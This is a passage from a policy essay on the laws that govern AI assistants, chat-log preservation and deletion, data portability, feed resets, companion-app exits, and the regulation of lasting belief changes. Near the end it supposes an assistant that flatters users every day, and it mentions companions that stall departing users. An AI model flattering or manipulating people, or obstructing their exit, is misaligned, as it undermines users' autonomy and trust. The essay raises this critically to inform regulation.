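A legal duty to preserve evidence can override a user's request to delete their chats. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's answers kept as possible evidence. In January 2025, the judge refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI's later replies did not say whether it would. In May, the judge ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

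According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free ChatGPT and most personal subscriptions, but not Enterprise or Edu. The duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025. Under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still had to store the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the users were.

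In October 2025, OpenAI said that it still held data from April to September, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that the company could use it only to meet legal obligations. If so, the stored chats no longer influenced anyone's answers, but people who had deleted them for privacy still had not got the deletion they were promised.

In July 2026, the publishers also asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The copyright claims were awaiting a ruling in early November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A company has reason to keep too much data if it expects to be sued, and to keep little if it has promised deletion. A better order would have made OpenAI preserve a random sample of logs with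 names removed, if that was enough to show how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

### Taking data to a competitor

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people receive their data in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have one company send that data directly to another. It covers only data that the person "provided", and only if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Under guidelines that the EDPB endorsed in 2018, "provided" data includes what a company observes, such as a search history, but not what it infers.

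Ines could therefore take her chats with her, but Article 20 would not entitle her to take the assistant's conclusions about her. She could ask to see those conclusions under Article 15, the right of access, but that article does not require the company to send them to a competitor. California's law is broader on this point, because the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose their internal inferences about a consumer who asks for her data.

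Some inferences are useful and others are mistakes, like Nora's vaccine note, so it is debatable whether they should move. The voluntary principles in the Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* would cover many inferences, because the principles include data used for customization. The best rule would give people the inferences in a separate, readable file, so they could move the useful ones and drop the rest.

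The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(9) requires a gatekeeper to give users, and any company they authorize, free and continuous access to data the users provided or generated through their activity. This would let a new assistant receive updates automatically instead of a single ZIP file. But the duty applies only to services the European Commission has designated. The act can cover virtual assistants, but none had been designated by the end of 2025. A chatbot built into a designated service, such as a search engine, might be covered through that service, while a separate app would need its own designation.

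Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 and effective July 1, 2026, requires social media companies to let users move their data, including their connections to other people, through an open interface. This addresses one reason leaving a feed is hard. The act defines social media by features such as user profiles and posts that others can see, so it does not appear to cover private conversations with an assistant.

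Regulators could test portability cheaply by exporting a test account, comparing the file with what the company discloses under the right of access, and trying to load it into another product. Few public cases show them doing this. The first fines under the Digital Markets Act, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, concerned other duties.

### Resetting a feed or opting out

The EU's Digital Services Act deals mainly with opting out. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several ways of ranking posts, users must be able to switch between them easily, at any time, from the place where the posts appear. Article 38 covers platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one way of ranking that does not rely on profiling.

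Neither article requires a reset. A person who turns profiling off and later turns it back on may get their old profile back. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer, because they recommend that platforms let minors reset their recommended feeds completely and permanently. They also recommend giving more weight to what minors say they want than to what the platform infers from their behaviour. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its duty to protect minors under Article 28.

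"Completely and permanently" is a demanding standard. A reset profile can fill again with the same interests within a few hundred clicks, so a regulator could not treat the return of diet videos as proof of a breach. It would have to compare the reset account with a new account used in the same way.

A court in Amsterdam has shown that these duties can be enforced without waiting for the Commission. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram hid the option of a feed without profiling and kept switching people back to the profiled feed, as Fabbri describes. On October 2, 2025, the court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve each user's choice. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million, and Meta said it would appeal. Anyone could check whether the choice lasted by closing and reopening the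 app, so the case needed no evidence about users' beliefs or the inner workings of the algorithm.

Since March 2022, China's regulations on recommendation algorithms have required providers to let users turn off personalized recommendations and select or delete the tags the system uses to describe their personal characteristics. Changing tags is more like editing a profile than resetting it. The tag requirement works well for a system with readable tags, such as "interested in diets", but is harder to apply to one that represents a user only by a list of numbers, as X's feed may. A provider could let users delete a few tags while still using the numbers to choose what they see, so an inspector would need to check whether deleting a tag changes the feed.

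### Companions, manipulation and cancellation

Laws on companion chatbots focus on safety and disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements, adds reminders for minors to take a break, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. A reminder may help someone end a conversation, but neither law gives users a way to take a companion's memory with them or requires notice before a company changes how the companion behaves.

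Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that dozens of state bills address chatbot safety, but fewer deal with privacy. One model bill from the Consumer Federation of America raises the questions of whether users should have a right to their own chat logs and whether companies may use inferences from chats for advertising. Zweifel-Keegan adds that rules that cover only users' messages and chatbots' replies could miss the intermediate steps that companies also store.

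The GUARD Act, a US Senate proposal, would ban companion chatbots for minors. The ban would prevent minors from forming new attachments but would abruptly end existing ones. Such a law should give young users notice and a way to save their conversations, for the same reasons that notice matters when a provider retires a model.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike AI services. Providers of emotional companionship would have to offer a convenient way to exit, stop promptly when a user asked to leave, and let users delete their chat records. An inspector could test the rule on leaving by sending services staged goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

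Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban applies when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

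A companion's promise of "one more thing" might meet the first three conditions, but a delay of a minute and a half is not significant harm. An assistant that slants two years of conversations about housing might not be using a manipulative technique. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but no penalty under it appears to be public. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025 over its legal basis for using personal data and its lack of age checks, not over how it treated people who wanted to leave.

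Subscription law has a stronger record. The FTC's "click to cancel" rule would have required cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but a federal court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. An older law still requires online sellers to give subscribers a simple way to stop recurring charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made cancelling difficult. In a speech, FTC official Mufarrige (2026) also cited actions against Uber and the gym chain LA Fitness.

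These rules would help someone with a paid companion, but they end the payments without ending the use of data, and a free app has no subscription to cancel. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large social media platforms to provide a clear button for deleting an account, and pressing it also counts as a request to delete the user's personal information. Legislators could extend this rule to assistants and companion apps.

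| Operation | Main legal duty | Available test | Enforcement record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting memory | GDPR Article 17; California's privacy act | Matched accounts with invented facts | Many complaints in the EU, mostly small fines |
| Deleting a model | FTC orders; orders under the GDPR | Inspection, or the company's certification | FTC orders since 2019, but less appetite in 2026 |
| Taking data elsewhere | GDPR Article 20; Digital Markets Act Article 6(9); Utah's act for social media | Export, compare and import | Few public cases |
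| Opting out of profiling | Digital Services Act Articles 27 and 38; China's algorithm rules | Choose the option and reopen the app | Dutch order against Meta |
| Resetting a feed | EU guidelines for minors; tag deletion in China | Reset account against a new one | No known penalty for a failed reset |
| Cancelling a subscription | US and state subscription laws | Time and steps needed to cancel | Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement |
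| Leaving a companion | Few direct duties; AI Act Article 5 in severe cases | Staged goodbyes | No known penalty for obstructing exit |
| Reversing a belief | None | Trial with three groups | None |

### Could a law require beliefs to go back?

A legal duty to address lingering beliefs would have some precedent, because the law has occasionally tried to correct beliefs that a company created. For decades, advertisements told Americans that Listerine mouthwash helped prevent colds. The FTC expected this false belief to outlast the campaign, so in the 1970s it ordered Listerine's maker to state in future advertisements that the mouthwash would not prevent colds or sore throats. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1977.

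But the order only required the company to run the correction until it had spent about $10 million on advertising. It did not require any particular share of the public to change its mind, and later surveys found that many people still believed the claim even though the company had complied. The case also involved one false statement that everyone could read, whereas a personalized assistant gives different answers to different people, and many of its effects involve no false statement.

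A duty to reverse beliefs would need a standard that a regulator can measure. Suppose a law required former users to recover at least half of the change a system caused, and the change was as large as the one from turning on X's algorithm. Even with 4,360 people in each group, a regulator could be 95% confident of a breach only if measured recovery was about 11% or lower. If a company's former users had actually recovered only 30%, the regulator would usually be unable to establish a breach. The test would work better for larger effects, so a legislator could limit the duty to those, but the law would then not cover small effects on hundreds of millions of people.

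The duty would also have to hold a company responsible only for what it caused. An average can show that a system changed its users as a group, but a person seeking compensation usually has to show that it more likely than not changed them. In cases about toxic chemicals, some American courts ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk of the illness. In the X experiment, 11.7% of people who turned the algorithm on ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. If the algorithm put nobody off following such accounts, its share of responsibility is

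(11.7 − 8.0) / 11.7 = 32%

For any one of these people, the algorithm was therefore probably not the reason they followed such accounts, but it increased the number who did by almost half. Individual lawsuits would miss this kind of effect, while a regulator concerned with the whole group could act on it.

The remedy causes the most trouble, because a company could meet a target for users' beliefs by influencing people again after they had chosen to leave, even if that meant arguing Ruth out of a correct belief. Limiting the duty to false beliefs would rule out cases like hers, but an official would then have to decide which beliefs are false, even where the evidence is mixed. Governments that want to steer opinion would find that power attractive.

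In the United States, a state law requiring assistants to push users back towards their old opinions might also conflict with federal policy, because it would require companies to steer what their models say. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC, in a proposed statement from July 2026, warns that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to satisfy state AI laws risk deceiving consumers.

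A narrower duty avoids most of these objections. The law could require a company that discovers a faulty version of its assistant made specific false claims to notify the people who received them and offer a correction, much as a carmaker recalls a faulty part. The company could use its logs to identify those people, it would comply by sending the notice, and users could ignore the correction. Costello and colleagues found that such corrections can work, at least in the short term. But they would not help with a slanted choice of facts, and a notice would not reach people who had already deleted their chats and left no address.

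### Testing what companies do

Duties on process require a company to take certain steps and show that they work, without promising any result in people's minds. For deletion, a regulator could run a test with matched accounts and invented facts. If none of n answers reveals a deleted fact, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly

3 / n

so 300 clean answers put it below 1%. This assumes that the answers are independent, which requires many accounts and facts rather than one question asked 300 times. The whole test would need only a small team, not the thousands of participants in a trial of beliefs.

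An exit trial would also be manageable. If 400 people who wanted to leave a companion app tried to, and 90% succeeded, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Regulators could publish the success rate, how long leaving took, and what people lost. They should not require every user to succeed, because some will change their minds for good reasons.

Outside tests cannot show whether a company still uses a deleted record internally, so large providers would need inspections as well. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, but each platform pays for its own, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Regulators could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor or repeating some tests themselves. Giving outside researchers access to data also helps. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December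 2025, was partly for obstructing such access.

These duties cost money, and a small company might have to rebuild its memory system to track which notes came from which chats. Regulators can scale the requirements by number of users, as the Digital Services Act does. A start-up could meet a simpler rule, such as storing only summaries it can rebuild. Companies that design for deletion from the beginning will also pay less, since Ohrimenko's system did so without a large loss of accuracy.

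Privacy is a more awkward objection, because proving what happened to data can require keeping more of it. A record of every note's origin is a detailed history of the user. Testing deletion with invented people avoids this problem, since no real person's chats are involved. When a user leaves, the company should give them a copy of its record of what the assistant told them, then delete its own.

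Free speech protections limit some legal duties much more than others. The US Supreme Court found in 2024 that a platform's choice of which posts to display can be protected speech, though it left open how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A requirement to promote certain views would be hard to defend under that ruling. Duties to delete a profile or preserve a user's setting are easier to justify because they do not require a company to express an opinion. Europe's right to erasure has an exception for free expression, so a person cannot use it to remove a newspaper's accurate report about them.

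The most serious weakness of process duties is that a company can meet all of them and still change what millions of people believe. It could delete user data completely and let everyone leave in one click, yet run an assistant that flatters its users every day until they leave. The Digital Services Act offers a partial answer by requiring very large platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to public debate, elections and mental wellbeing, among other things, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Legislators could apply the same duty to the largest assistants and require them to let independent researchers measure changes in belief, including after people leave. Companies would not have to meet a target for how far beliefs recover, but the regulator could ask a company to justify keeping a version that caused a much larger lasting change in users' beliefs than an equally useful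 one.
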